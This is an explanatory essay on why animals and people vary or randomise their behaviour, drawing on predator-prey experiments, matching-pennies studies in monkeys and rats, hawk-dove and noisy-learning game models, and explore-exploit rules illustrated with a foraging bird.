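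When the prey predictably fled directly away, which made for a longer chase, the fish learnt to approach faster even before it moved. Fish with unpredictable prey could not do this and approached at intermediate speeds. Although a faster approach led to a quicker capture, unpredictable prey did not last longer than predictable prey in the 325 trials that Szopa-Comley and Ioannou used to compare capture times.

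One reason is that the fish could compensate during the chase. When the prey fled partly towards the fish, fish chasing unpredictable prey reached higher accelerations. Fish with predictable prey also seem to have used their knowledge to save effort rather than to catch the prey as fast as possible. They approached more slowly when they expected an easy chase, although a fast approach would have shortened that chase too.

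Unlike the cichlids, the predator in the escape game can't correct a wrong guess. Suppose it could usually recover, so that the prey survived a wrong guess with probability 0.65 instead of 1. The prey's best mixture would then be to flee left 90% of the time, which would guarantee a survival probability of 0.605, hardly better than the 0.6 from always fleeing left. Unpredictability should therefore matter most against predators that can't change course once they have struck. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou suggest ambush predators as a likely case, and cite work on tentacled snakes, which exploit the standard escape turn of fish by predicting where it will lead.

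The experiment has other limits. The prey fled slowly and never turned again, so it did not test the zigzag paths that first suggested the idea of protean behaviour. The analysis of capture times left out chases longer than ten seconds, on the grounds that the fish were probably not motivated. If unpredictable prey sometimes made a fish lose interest, the analysis would have understated their advantage. The extra acceleration may also be a burden for a predator in the wild, which could lead it to hunt something else.

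Other studies with animal predators also give mixed results. Sandhu and colleagues cite one in which docile jumping spiders caught predictable prey more easily, but aggressive ones did better against unpredictable prey. In *Prey movement, size, and glossiness interact to impact praying mantid attack behaviors*, mantises did not get better with practice at attacking animated prey. Half of the animations moved erratically, which may have made learning difficult, though there could be other causes.

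The most favourable result comes from real attacks on living prey. *Dietary Escitalopram Reduces Movement Variability and Enhances Behavioral Predictability in Drosophila melanogaster* (Kolbjonoks, Popovs and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the group's earlier experiments, spiders were less likely to catch fruit flies whose turning was more variable. This would be stronger evidence if the flies were known to be alike in other ways, such as speed.

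### Is irregular escape a strategy or a failure of control?

Prey may also vary their escapes for reasons unrelated to outwitting a predator. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou suggest that an animal's body or senses may limit how accurately it can choose a direction, or that several directions may be equally good. As with the yeast proteins, the variation may persist without being useful.

Winter, Wirsching and Schielzeth (2023), in *Condition dependence of (un)predictability in escape behavior of a grasshopper species*, tried to tell these explanations apart. A sick animal should escape more irregularly than a healthy one if irregularity results from poor control, and less irregularly if it takes effort. They injected 66 steppe grasshoppers with dead bacteria to provoke an immune response, left another 66 untreated, and chased each one ten times with a moving device.

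The injected grasshoppers varied less in how far they jumped, as would be expected if being unpredictable takes effort, but they also jumped less far, 51 centimetres on average compared with 64, and the variation shrank roughly in proportion. The injection had no detectable effect on how much the jump's direction varied, or the distance at which the grasshopper took flight. Direction is what a pursuing predator would most need to predict, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that grasshoppers put effort into being unpredictable.

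### Can animals randomise when it pays?

Randomising well is difficult because an animal's brain normally learns from what worked last time. Researchers test this ability with a game called matching pennies, in which two players each choose one of two options. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both players choose each option half of the time, with no pattern from one round to the next.

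In *Reinforcement learning and decision making in monkeys during a competitive game*, Lee, Conroy and colleagues (2004) trained monkeys to play against a computer, choosing with eye movements. The review *Neural correlates of economic game playing* describes how rhesus monkeys adapted to different computer opponents. When the computer chose at random, the monkeys tended to favour one option. This did not lower their chance of winning, because every strategy wins half of the time against a random opponent.

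When the computer began to exploit any preference for one option, the monkeys chose each about equally often, but they still tended to repeat a choice that had just won and to switch after a loss. A player that always followed this rule would be completely predictable to anyone who knew its last choice and the result. When the computer also looked for patterns like this, the monkeys' choices became less dependent on previous rounds. *Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games* reports that the monkeys had plenty of practice, with each of the three playing between about 28,000 and 70,000 rounds against each program that exploited their habits.

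The monkeys became only as unpredictable as each opponent forced them to be. Learning from wins and losses would explain this without a special ability to choose at random. An animal could also win with a deterministic strategy, by working out what the computer was about to predict and doing the opposite.

In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014) tried to distinguish these possibilities in rats. A rat chose between a left and a right port, and could get a reward only if a computer program had failed to predict its choice. A rat that chose at random would beat the program half of the time. The experiment used three programs of increasing strength, with 12 or 13 rats facing each one. The weakest acted only on strong biases, while the strongest used a machine-learning method that combines many weak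 trends into one prediction.

The rats won 41.6% of the time in their first session against the weakest program. With practice, some reached 60%, more than random choice could achieve, so they must have learnt something about how the program made its predictions. When Tervo and colleagues replayed the rats' choices against the strongest program, the success rate fell to 30.6%, so the choices contained patterns that the weakest program had not detected. But the choices of rats that actually played the strongest program had fewer patterns to exploit, so these rats won about as often in their first session as those that played the weakest.

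Tervo and colleagues then changed the rules without signalling the change to the rats. One sequence, such as left, left, right, now always earned a reward, while other choices earned one only occasionally. A rat that repeated the sequence perfectly would get a reward on a third of its choices. Rats that had played against the intermediate program found the sequence and were earning rewards on about 24% of choices by the third session, as many as rats with long training. Rats that had played against the strongest program earned rewards on 14.5% of choices, no more than random choice would give.

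Rats from both groups performed the rewarded sequence about equally often in the first session, so both had the chance to discover it. Tervo and colleagues also simulated a range of deterministic learners that chose whichever port had yielded the most reward after a given recent history. None did both as well as the rats against the strongest program and as badly on the hidden sequence. The simplest explanation is that these rats had stopped using the results of their choices to decide what to do next.

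This experiment is the best evidence that an animal can switch to something like random choice when an opponent defeats its other strategies. It also shows a drawback, because rats that ignored the results of their past choices missed an easy source of food. The experiment does not show whether the rats' choices involved chance inside the brain, since any process that ignored past rewards and produced few patterns would give the same result.

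Choosing at random protects a player that can't outwit its opponent, but a player that can may do better by predicting the opponent's move. In *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure*, people played a fox-and-rabbit game. They tended to choose more randomly after losing, and those who did this most were less successful against both simulated and human opponents. The paper still describes random choice as a safe fallback, because it limits how much a strong opponent can gain by predicting a player's moves. In the escape game, a prey animal that knows the predator will guess left is certain to survive if it runs right, but one that misjudges the predator may survive only 20% of the time.

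Most animals fall short of ideal random play. *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game* notes that macaques, chimpanzees, pigeons and rats depart from it, and finds that mice also win less often than they could. People who try to choose at random switch between options too often. But a real predator may be worse at finding patterns than Tervo and colleagues' strongest program, so imperfect randomness could be good enough.

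### Survival in the wild

Studies of wild animals can measure survival directly, but they rarely show whether a predator's or rival's predictions affected it. *Movement predictability of individual barn owls facilitates estimation of home range size* describes 74 owls tracked in an Israeli farming valley, with a record of how far each flew from its roost every night. The most predictable owl's nightly distance typically varied by 0.35 kilometres around its own average, and the least predictable owl's by more than 5 kilometres. Twenty-two owls died, and the predictable ones were more likely to die.

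Gulotta and colleagues say that collisions with vehicles caused most of these owls' deaths. Cars don't learn an owl's habits, so the result is poor evidence that animals benefit from being hard to predict. An owl with a regular route across a busy road could be in danger simply because it crosses so often. Age may also play a part, since adults were more predictable than young owls and made up 66% of those hit by cars but only 42% of those tracked. The analysis allowed for age, but it couldn't allow for every difference in how adults and young birds hunt.

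Unlike cars, hunters and predators can learn where their prey tends to be. Of the 108 turkeys that Gulotta and colleagues studied, hunters killed 27 and natural predators killed 17. There is strong evidence that natural predators tended to kill the birds whose activity was more predictable. Hunters tended to kill the less predictable birds, but this tendency was weak, and its 95% credible interval included no effect.

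Hunters and natural predators both killed more of the turkeys that kept a predictable distance from open ground. But those turkeys also tended to stay closer to open ground (a correlation of 0.59), where they were easier to see. Gulotta and colleagues say they can't tell whether selection acted on predictability or closeness, and suggest experiments that change one without the other. The birds also kept more predictable distances from risky places during the hunting season than before it, although this was when most of them died.

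Even if predictability itself harmed the turkeys, it may have done so by making them easier to find, before any chase began. The escape game and the robotic prey concern what happens after an attack starts. An animal could benefit from varying where it feeds each day and still do best to run for the same burrow every time it is attacked.

Evidence about rivals of the same species is also mixed. Winter and colleagues cite a study of deer in which males that were moderately predictable in fights had more mating success than very predictable or very unpredictable ones. They also cite a study in which consistently aggressive male spiders were more likely to win contests. A rival may give way if it knows its opponent will fight, in which case the opponent gains from being predictable.

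## When partners respond: the value of consistent and of erratic behaviour

The hawk–dove game shows when an animal gains from being predictable to its rivals.

Suppose two animals contest a resource worth 6 points. A hawk fights for it, and a dove gives way to a hawk. When two hawks meet, each wins half of the time and the loser suffers an injury worth −20 points, so they average −7 each. Two doves average 3 each.

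| Payoff to the first animal | Rival plays hawk | Rival plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Plays hawk | −7 | 6 |
| Plays dove | 0 | 3 |

If rivals play hawk with probability *p*, an animal that plays hawk averages 6 − 13*p* and one that plays dove averages 3 − 3*p*. Both average 2.1 when *p* = 0.3. Playing hawk does better than playing dove when *p* is lower than that, and worse when it is higher.

### How consistency comes to pay

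Wolf, Van Doorn and Weissing (2011) argue in *On the coevolution of social responsiveness and behavioural consistency* that consistent behaviour can benefit an animal by making it predictable. An earlier version of their model appears in Wolf's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Individual Differences* (2009). In the model, animals meet in random pairs for many rounds, and each plays hawk with a probability that it inherits and keeps for life. The payoffs in the table are those of Wolf's simulations multiplied by 20.

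At first, no animal responds to another's past behaviour, so consistency brings no advantage. As long as 30% of all choices are hawk, an animal that always fights, one that never fights and one that randomises all have an average payoff of 2.1. In simulations of 5,000 animals with 50 contests each per generation, populations evolved towards randomisers that played hawk about 30% of the time, even when the population began as 30% permanent hawks and 70% permanent doves. Mutation and drift kept small differences between individuals.

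Now suppose a mutant remembers what its rival did in the rival's last contest and does the opposite, a rule that Wolf takes from Johnstone (2001), in *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*. If every rival plays hawk exactly 30% of the time, the last contest gives no clue to the next one. But if half of them play hawk 20% of the time and half 40%, a rival that has just played hawk will do so again with probability 33%. One that has just played dove will play hawk next with probability 29%. Since the break-even point is 30%, the mutant chooses the better reply slightly more often than chance, and averages 2.2 points instead of 2.1. In general, while responders are rare, each gains

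10 × (variance in *p*) − (cost of responding)

per contest, where 10 is half the cost of an injury. Responders can therefore invade if individuals differ enough to repay the effort of watching them.

Once there are responders, an unresponsive animal's record affects how others treat it. Responders always give way to a permanent hawk, which gets 6 points from each of them. They always attack a permanent dove, which gets nothing but is never hurt. An animal that plays hawk with probability *p* averages 10*p*² − 4*p* against responders, which is −0.3 at *p* = 0.3. It does poorly because responders attack it whenever it gave way last time, and it sometimes fights back. The average payoff is lowest at *p* = 0.2 and rises on either side, so selection pushes animals towards always fighting or never fighting. *The evolution of animal 'personalities'* (Weissing, Wolf and van Doorn, 2010) describes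 this as responders exploiting consistent individuals less than inconsistent ones.

As animals become more consistent, their last contest better predicts their next, so responding to it becomes more beneficial. More responders, in turn, make consistency more beneficial. But responders cannot take over completely, because in a population made up only of responders, each would play hawk half the time and average 0.5 points, while a permanent hawk would get 6. Permanent hawks cannot take over either, because they would meet each other more often as they spread.

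Wolf shows that the population ends up as a mix of responders, permanent hawks and permanent doves. In a simulation where responders could arise only after 30,000 generations, they spread, and the unresponsive animals split into the two consistent types. With the payoffs in the table, and if responding reduces an animal's payoff only negligibly, Wolf's equations give about 45% responders, 44% permanent hawks and 11% permanent doves.

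All three types follow deterministic strategies. A responder's behaviour varies between contests, but this is plasticity, because its rivals' records determine what it does. Selection has therefore eliminated randomisation from a population that originally consisted of randomisers.

The animals end up worse off on average. Both rivals fight in about 27% of contests in the final population, compared with 9% among the randomisers, and the average payoff drops from 2.1 points to about 0.3. Selection favours each step because it benefits the animals that take it, even though the extra injuries lower the population's average payoff.

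### How far the argument reaches

The model includes some consistency from the start, because each unresponsive animal keeps the same probability for life. The thesis doesn't model a version without this assumption, but Wolf expects one would behave similarly, since chance would sometimes produce animals whose early and late behaviour matched, and responders could then spread. Wolf also reports that the results hold when responders have imperfect information or make mistakes.

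Wolf says that animals also gain from being predictable outside fights, when partners need to coordinate or when individuals compete to be chosen as partners. Predictability can also help an animal exploit a partner. For example, a parent that consistently does little for its young may force the other parent to do more. Wolf describes a similar feedback in the model in *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness*. Small, lasting differences in trustworthiness favour animals that check a partner's record before trusting it, and these animals can then push partners to become either more or less trustworthy.

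Behaviour can be consistent even when no one responds to its consistency. Practice may make an action easier to repeat, or one gene may affect behaviour at several ages. Dingemanse and Wolf (2010), in *Recent models for adaptive personality differences*, review a model of two animals that forage from a shared refuge. The one with lower energy reserves comes out first and goes back last, and feeding in this way keeps the difference in reserves stable. The pair would behave consistently even if neither animal tracked the other's past behaviour. A test of Wolf and colleagues' idea therefore has to show that consistent animals do better because of how others treat them.

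### Sticklebacks and water dragons

*Individuals that are consistent in risk-taking benefit during collective foraging* (Ioannou and Dall, 2016) describes an experiment with 36 three-spined sticklebacks that tested whether consistent fish do better in company. Each fish started in a dark refuge and had to cross an open arena to reach food. It did this twice alone, twice in a pair and twice in a group of four. Ioannou and Dall measured a fish's boldness by its average time to leave the refuge when alone, and its consistency by the difference between its two solo times. The two measures were unrelated, so the researchers could study the effect of each separately.

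In pairs, the more consistent fish was more likely to leave first and ate a larger share of the food. Both effects were statistically significant, but not by much (*P* = 0.03 for each). Consistent fish that did not leave first followed quickly whether their partner was bold or shy, while inconsistent ones followed quickly only if the partner was bold. Ioannou and Dall had expected consistent fish to be poor followers, because they might pay less attention to others.

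In groups of four, a fish was likely to lead only if it was both bolder and more consistent than the others. Consistency had no detectable direct effect on how much a fish ate, although fish that left first got more food.

These results show that consistent fish had an advantage, but not that it came from being predictable. In pairs, the effect of consistency on food was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for which fish left first. A fish that gets to the food early can eat before its partner arrives, whether or not the partner could predict its behaviour. The measure of consistency is also crude, because an erratic fish may by chance leave at similar times in two tests. Ioannou and Dall reply that if the measure were pure noise, it would not have predicted several kinds of behaviour in groups. They accept that they can't tell whether inconsistent fish were less predictable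 or were responding to changes in conditions.

The field evidence comes from eastern water dragons, large lizards that live at high density in a city park in Brisbane. In *Sex-specific associations between social behaviour, its predictability and fitness*, Class, Strickland and colleagues used 30,475 sightings of 386 individuals over four years. For each sighting they calculated the distance to the nearest other lizard, leaving out animals that were fighting or mating. They used a double hierarchical model to estimate each lizard's average distance and how predictable that distance was.

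Females that kept more predictable distances lived longer. The model predicts that a female at the more predictable quartile survives 4.55 years on average, about 12 weeks longer than the 4.32 years for one at the less predictable quartile. For males, the figures were 3.77 and 3.91 years, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Predictability had no clear link with reproductive success in either sex, though there was weak evidence that unpredictable males had more offspring over their lives.

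Predictable females may have lived longer because they tolerated neighbours rather than because they were predictable. Females that stayed closer to others were also much more predictable, with a correlation of 0.79, and closeness was associated with a similar increase in lifespan. Class and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which remains open because they modelled closeness and predictability separately. In males the two traits were not correlated, and only closeness was associated with longer life.

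Class and colleagues suggest that neighbours may enforce predictability in crowded places. This would lead us to expect females, which live at higher densities than males, to be more predictable, but on average they were not. The distance to the nearest lizard also depends on the other lizard's behaviour and on visitors to a busy park. Nobody recorded whether neighbours treated predictable females differently, so the study does not test the central step of Wolf and colleagues' argument.

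### When erratic learning pays

Animals in the hawk–dove model inherit a fixed way of playing. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, instead consider players that learn while they interact, and reach a result that seems to point the other way. At each step, one player, picked at random, compares its payoff with what the other action would have given against its partner's current action. It switches with probability

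1/(1 + e^(−*βg*))

where *g* is the gain from switching, which is negative if switching would make things worse. The number *β* is the player's payoff sensitivity, or how reliably it moves to the better option. At *β* = 0 the player tosses a fair coin whatever the payoffs. With a very large *β* it always moves to the better option and never to the worse one, so its learning is effectively deterministic. In between, it makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake.

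Two players with fixed sensitivities interact for a long time, and each player's average payoff is its fitness. Offspring inherit their parent's sensitivity, with small mutations. The model does not penalise sensitivity itself, so if perfect learning does not evolve, saved effort cannot be the reason.

Couto and colleagues prove that selection always raises sensitivity from zero, except in degenerate games. What happens next depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, although both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The more sensitive learner defects more often and earns more, so sensitivity usually rises without limit, and average payoffs fall as everyone learns to defect. Exceptions occur when defecting against a cooperator gains very little, because a player that sometimes cooperates can then make its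 partner more likely to cooperate too.

### The snowdrift example

In many snowdrift games, selection stops at a finite sensitivity. In these games, each player would rather let the other do a job, but would rather do it alone than leave it undone. The Max Planck Society's *When noisy decision-making becomes a strategic advantage* gives the example of a shared office kitchen. With Couto and colleagues' payoffs, two people who both clean get 1 each. If only one cleans, the cleaner gets 0.1 and the other 1.5. If neither cleans, both get 0.

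Suppose an erratic learner with a sensitivity of 2 shares the kitchen with a sensitive one at 16. The model's equations give the following long-run pattern:

| Outcome | Share of the time | Erratic learner gets | Sensitive learner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 7% | 1 | 1 |
| Only the erratic learner cleans | 35% | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Only the sensitive learner cleans | 42% | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Neither cleans | 16% | 0 | 0 |

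The erratic learner's average payoff is about 0.74 and the sensitive learner's is about 0.63, because the sensitive learner does more of the cleaning. When the erratic learner is cleaning alone, stopping would lower its payoff by only 0.1, and with a sensitivity of 2 it stops with probability 45% each time it reconsiders. If it stops, nobody is cleaning. The sensitive learner then starts with probability 83% when its turn comes, compared with 55% for the erratic learner, so the sensitive learner is more likely to end up cleaning. Once it is cleaning, it stops with a probability of only 17% each time it reconsiders.

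The erratic learner also makes mistakes that hurt it. While its partner is cleaning, it joins in with probability 27% each time it reconsiders, although this lowers its payoff from 1.5 to 1. The sensitive learner then almost always stops at its next chance, which may leave the erratic learner cleaning alone. But this mistake is less common than the one that helps, because it lowers the erratic learner's immediate payoff by five times as much.

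Most of the payoff gap between an erratic learner and a sensitive partner comes from the sensitive learner's loss. Two learners with a sensitivity of 16 would earn 0.73 each. If one of them became erratic, with a sensitivity of 2, its own payoff would rise by only about 1%, while its partner's would fall by about 14%. Two erratic learners would earn 0.62 each, slightly less than a sensitive learner gets with an erratic partner. If 2 and 16 are the only choices, each player therefore does best by choosing the one its partner doesn't.

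When sensitivity can take any value, the population in this example settles at 5.58, and neither more nor less erratic mutants can invade. A learner with that sensitivity chooses more reliably when more is at stake, taking up a gain of 0.5 with probability 94% but a gain of 0.1 with probability only 64%. Couto and colleagues find that sensitivity settles at a finite value in every snowdrift game where, as here, a player gains more by leaving the job to a willing partner than by doing it when the partner won't.

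### Populations that split

In a stag hunt, two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but a hunter who is unsure of the other is often safer hunting hare. Each wants to match what the other does. Couto and colleagues find that the population splits in some games where hare is the safer choice. Sensitivity to payoffs first rises, to about 3 in their example, and then one group evolves towards nearly random choice while another becomes highly sensitive. Two equally sensitive learners increasingly settle on hare as their sensitivity rises. But an erratic learner sometimes tries for a stag without good reason, and a sensitive partner quickly joins in, so this pair hunts stag together more often.

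*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that two learning agents can reach the better outcome of a repeated stag hunt if they learn slowly and are prone to mistakes. Couto and colleagues also found finite sensitivities in some games under each of four other learning rules, and they found all three patterns (unlimited rise, a finite value and a split) in three-player games. The details differed considerably between learning rules, so the result is more secure as a general possibility than as a prediction for any particular game.

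### Being readable and being slow to yield

In both models, an animal gains when a flexible partner adjusts to it. Responders give way to a permanent hawk because its record shows that it will fight, so the hawk benefits from being predictable. In the other model, the sensitive learner ends up doing more of the cleaning because its erratic partner is slow to yield. The sensitive learner knows nothing about its partner's record and reacts only to what the partner is doing now, so the erratic learner would benefit even if nobody could tell that it was erratic.

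The erratic learner may benefit from being slow to yield rather than from randomness itself. In the kitchen example, a player that never cleaned would earn about 1.25 against the sensitive learner, far more than 0.74, with a strategy that is deterministic and as predictable as a permanent hawk's. Two such players would get nothing from each other, just as two permanent hawks injure each other. Players in Couto and colleagues' main model cannot inherit a refusal to clean. They can become slower to yield only by becoming less sensitive, which also makes the rest of their behaviour more erratic. The model therefore shows that selection does not always produce perfectly reliable learning, but it is weaker evidence that a randomising learner would beat every deterministic alternative.

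The evidence for both mechanisms comes mainly from models. The stickleback and water dragon studies provide some evidence that consistent animals can do better, but they do not show that partners' responses were the cause. Couto and colleagues did not measure whether animals or people inherit differences in payoff sensitivity, or whether less sensitive learners leave more offspring.

An experiment could separate the two mechanisms by controlling whether animals see each other's past contests. If Wolf and colleagues are right, hiding an animal's past contests from its partner should remove the benefit of being consistent, but an erratic learner should keep its advantage because its partner never used that information.

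## Exploration: whether learning needs randomness

An animal with no rival or partner to consider may still have reason to vary its behaviour, because it may not know which option is best. Suppose a bird knows a feeding place that yields 0.6 units of food per visit. It has never tried a second place, which is equally likely to yield 0.9 units on every visit or 0.1 units on every visit. One visit would reveal which.

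The first visit to the new place yields 0.5 on average, 0.1 less than the familiar place. After that, the bird can stay with the new place if it is good and return to the familiar one if it isn't, so its later visits average (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75, a gain of 0.15 each. Trying the new place first is therefore better on average if the bird has at least two visits left. The expected total gain is 0.05 with two visits and 1.25 with ten.

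This is exploration, which means trying an option for the information it gives rather than for its expected immediate payoff. The best plan is deterministic. The bird tries the new place now, then uses whichever place is better. An observer might mistake the first visit for a random error, since the bird passes up the place with the higher expected yield. If the bird instead tossed a coin before each visit to decide whether to try the new place, it would learn which place is better one visit later on average and lose about 0.15.

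### Rules for exploring

Mathematicians call repeated choice among options of unknown value a bandit problem. The argument about nest sites applies here too, if each action's payoff includes how much the information gained would improve the agent's later choices. At least one of the best plans is therefore deterministic, as long as no opponent or partner responds to the agent's choices.

Finding such a plan can be very hard, because the number of possible histories grows quickly with the number of trials. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins simplified one class of bandit problems. The agent gives each option a score, now called the Gittins index, and always takes the option with the highest score. An option's index is the guaranteed payoff per trial that would be just as good as starting with that option and being free to switch to the guarantee later.

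In the bird's case, suppose that after each visit there is a probability *c* that it will live to make another. The index *v* of the untried place then satisfies

*v*/(1 − *c*) = 0.5 + *c*(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5*v*)/(1 − *c*)

The left side is the total from taking the guarantee on every visit, and the right side is the total from trying the new place first. Solving for *v* gives

*v* = (0.5 − 0.05*c*)/(1 − 0.5*c*)

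If *c* is 0.9, the bird can expect ten visits in all and the index is 0.83, so it should try the new place unless the familiar one yields more than 0.83. If *c* is 0, the index is the average yield, 0.5. The method gives the best plan when the options are independent, unchosen options don't change, and the chance of continuing stays the same.

Upper-confidence rules are easier to calculate. They add a bonus to each option's average payoff so far, and the bonus is larger for options that the agent has tried less often. One common version, for payoffs between 0 and 1, scores each option as

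average payoff + √(2 ln *t*/*n*)

where *t* is the total number of trials so far and *n* is the number spent on that option. Suppose that after 100 trials an agent has tried one option 90 times, with an average of 0.6, and another 10 times, with an average of 0.4. Their scores are 0.92 and 1.36, so the agent takes the second option next. If that option kept averaging 0.4, the agent would try it about 25 more times before returning to the first. Two agents with the same history would make exactly the same choices, apart from any ties.

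Other rules use chance. Programmers often use epsilon-greedy choice when they train artificial agents. It takes the option with the best record so far, except on a small fraction of trials, when it picks any option at random. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, draws a possible value for each option from the agent's current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw. An option's chance of being chosen therefore equals the probability, under those beliefs, that it is the best one.

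| Rule | Bird's average total over ten visits |
|---|---|
| Always use the familiar place | 6.00 |
| Epsilon-greedy, choosing at random on 10% of visits | 6.22 |
| Thompson sampling | 7.10 |
| Try the new place first, then use the better one | 7.25 |

The epsilon-greedy bird has only a 5% chance of trying the new place on each visit, so it usually makes all ten visits without trying it. If it does try it, it still chooses at random on some later visits, although it has nothing left to learn. Under Thompson sampling, the bird's first draw for the new place is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, so it has a 50% chance of going there first. Once it knows both yields, its draws no longer vary and its behaviour becomes deterministic.

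### What randomness adds

Random exploration requires little calculation. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, note that the best choices are too hard to compute in most explore-exploit problems, while random exploration can come close to them if the agent does it well. But a deterministic rule can also be simple. With two options, trying each once and then rechecking the worse one on every twentieth trial takes no more calculation than an epsilon-greedy rule.

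Random timing has an advantage over a fixed schedule when the agent has no model of how its surroundings change. An animal that checks a flower at dawn every tenth day will never discover that the flower produces nectar at noon, but one that checks at random times eventually will, even if it does not know that nectar production depends on the time of day.

Randomness can also help a group of searchers that can't coordinate. If ten birds with the same information follow the same deterministic rule, all ten may inspect the same one of ten unexplored places. If each bird picks a place at random, they will inspect about 6.5 different places on average. Birds that could agree on who goes where would cover all ten. A rule that sent each bird to the place nearest its own nest might also spread them out, much as birth order could divide a bet-hedging lineage. Randomness is therefore most useful to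 searchers that have no such differences to rely on.

### Search in bacteria and young songbirds

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food with very little information. It swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles briefly, and sets off again in a largely random direction. As it swims, it compares the concentration of certain chemicals with that of a few seconds earlier, and it tumbles less often when conditions are improving.

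In a simplified version, the cell can move only towards the food or away from it, and each tumble makes either direction equally likely. If runs towards the food last 1.5 seconds and runs away from it last 1 second, the cell approaches the food at an average of 20% of its swimming speed, ignoring the time it spends tumbling. The longer runs are plasticity because they are a response to a cue, but random turns let the cell benefit from that response without sensing which direction the food is in. A cell that could sense the direction would reach the food five times as fast by swimming straight to it.

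A young zebra finch faces a harder search, because it has to discover how to make the sounds of an adult's song with its own vocal muscles. It produces highly variable sounds and gradually settles on a stable copy. In *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit* (2005), Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee used a drug to temporarily silence LMAN, a brain area that sends signals to the pathway that controls singing. The young birds' songs quickly became much less variable, both in the sounds and in their order, and the variability returned when the drug wore off. The activity of LMAN's cells also differed greatly from one performance of the song to the next.

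The young birds' muscles can produce a steadier song when LMAN is silent, so their variability is not just clumsiness. According to *Bidirectional scaling of vocal variability by an avian cortico‐basal ganglia circuit*, increasing activity in this area makes song more variable, and decreasing it makes song less variable.

Song becomes more regular as the bird matures, but LMAN's connections to the singing pathway remain largely unchanged. *A neural circuit mechanism for regulating vocal variability during song learning* describes how a second area, which controls the song's timing, loses some of its connections to that pathway while the remaining ones grow stronger. This may make the pathway less sensitive to signals from LMAN.

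Selection for better learning plausibly explains a circuit that makes song variable while the bird is learning and has less effect afterwards. But silencing the circuit for a short time doesn't show how well a bird would learn without it. These experiments also don't show that the variation has to be random, since a bird could in principle work through possible sounds in a fixed order, although with many muscles to control it would have a very large number to try.

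### How people explore

*Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) distinguished two ways of exploring. Directed exploration favours options that would provide more information, as an upper-confidence rule does. Random exploration makes choices more variable, so a person sometimes takes an option that currently looks worse.

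Wang and Wilson repeated the experiment, called the Horizon Task, with 65 people. In each game, a participant chooses between two simulated slot machines with different average payouts. The experimenters dictate the first four choices to control what the participant knows. The participant then makes either one or six free choices. Information is more valuable when there are six, because the participant can use it in later choices, so the experimenters compare the first free choice in the two kinds of game.

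When participants had seen one machine pay out three times and the other only once, they chose the less familiar machine more often if they had six choices left. That is directed exploration. When they had seen each machine pay out twice, neither offered more information than the other, but participants with six choices left were still more likely to pick the one with the lower average so far. Wang and Wilson count this increase as random exploration. Their statistical model separates the two with the equation

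Δ*Q* = Δ*R* + *A*Δ*I* + *b* + *n*

where Δ*Q* is how much better the right-hand machine seems, Δ*R* is the difference in average payouts so far, Δ*I* is the difference in information, *b* is any preference for one side, and *n* is noise. The participant chooses the right-hand machine if Δ*Q* is above zero. Both the information bonus *A* and the spread of the noise were larger in the longer games.

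The noise in this model, like the noise in measurements of animals' predictability, includes the effects of anything the researchers left out, such as a habit of avoiding a machine whose last payout was low. To check for such habits, Wang and Wilson gave each participant every game twice, several minutes apart, with the same dictated choices and the same payouts. A person whose choices depended only on what they had seen would choose the same way both times. If chance alone made a person pick the worse-looking machine with probability *p*, the two choices would differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 32% when *p* is 20%.

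Participants fell between these extremes. Wang and Wilson estimate that what people had seen in the game determined at least 14% of the variability. The rest, up to 86%, could be random, but some of it may instead have come from differences in tiredness or attention between the two games. Both kinds of variability increased in proportion to each other when participants had more choices left.

It is less clear that the extra variability helped. Wang and Wilson acknowledge that when people have equal information about both machines, the best choice is the one with the higher average. Participants may have applied a rule that works well in less controlled situations, or taken less care over a choice because they had five more in which to correct it. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* reports that magnetic stimulation of one area at the front of the brain reduced directed exploration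 but left random exploration intact, which is evidence that the two are distinct. The review *Balancing exploration and exploitation with information and randomization* reports that many organisms use both.

### Mice that learn to vary their choices

In most experiments on variable behaviour, the rewards are partly random or the rules change, so it is hard to tell whether an animal generates variability or just reacts to uncertainty. Belkaid, Bousseyrol and colleagues (2020), in *Mice adaptively generate choice variability in a deterministic task*, removed the uncertainty. Mice moved between three marked spots in an open arena and received rewarding brain stimulation for reaching them. They could not earn two rewards in a row at the same spot, so they always had two spots to choose from.

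At first every move to a new spot earned a reward, and the mice mostly ran in circles. The researchers then began to reward variety. Before each move, a computer added each of the two possible next choices to the mouse's last nine and measured how complex the two resulting sequences were. The mouse earned a reward only for the choice that made the more complex sequence, or for either choice if the two were equally complex. Running in circles now earned nothing. A mouse choosing at random would succeed about 75% of the time, while one that learnt and repeated a suitable ten-choice sequence could succeed every time.

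Over ten sessions the mice became more variable, and their success rate approached 75%. In the last session, about two thirds of their sequences were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. But the mice doubled back on only 30% of moves, so their choices weren't perfectly random. The outcome of one choice had no detectable effect on the next, which rules out a simple habit of changing direction after a failure.

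Belkaid and colleagues simulated the task with artificial learners that could remember different numbers of past choices. Extra randomness made learners more successful if they remembered up to three choices and less successful if they remembered four or more. The mice behaved most like learners with short memories whose choices became more random over the sessions. Randomness was therefore a simple substitute for memory, but relying on it meant missing about a quarter of the available rewards.

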